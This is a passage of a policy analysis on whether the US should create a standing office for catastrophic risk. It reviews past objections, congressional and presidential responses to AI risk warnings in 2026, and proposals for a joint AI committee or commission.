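The money objection is the hardest to answer, because most of the known gaps need funding more than coordination. It counts for less against an office that could change agencies' budgets, but presidents and committees have the most reason to resist that kind of office. There is good evidence that such objections influenced earlier decisions. The Bush administration used the duplication argument in 2007, and the National Research Council rejected a national risk officer in 2010 partly because of the expertise the role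 would require. The published documents on S. 4488 contain no such objection to its interagency committee.

### What happened in 2026

Events in 2026 have mostly followed the pattern of a separate office for each alarm. In September, Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) described talks on an AI safety bill between Senators Amy Klobuchar (D-MN), Ted Cruz (R-TX) and John Thune (R-SD). But Congress still had no consensus, and Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

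Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force a few weeks later. According to the Associated Press, he said it would reach out to consumers, religious organizations and infrastructure companies as well as AI developers. The force does not cover all hazards, and it may not be permanent. Of the year's bills, the one to create a chief resilience officer on the NSC probably comes closest to proposing an all-hazards post, but Congress has not passed it. As of early December, no law or executive order appears to have created a standing office for catastrophic risk in general.

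Support for action on AI has grown. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. The count relies on one person's ratings. The AI model Claude drafted them, and Amram then checked those for nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members. Members who take the risk seriously may not support a new office.

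Some proposals would change how Congress works on AI. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for one committee drawn from both chambers. This would give AI a single committee responsible for it, which catastrophic risk in general lacks. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants a bipartisan commission of people from inside and outside government, like those that followed the Cold War and September 11. A commission could also lead Congress to create a broader office before a disaster happens. Congress created the post of National Cyber Director less than a year after a commission recommended it. But an AI commission would probably recommend an office only for AI unless Congress asked it to consider other catastrophes too.
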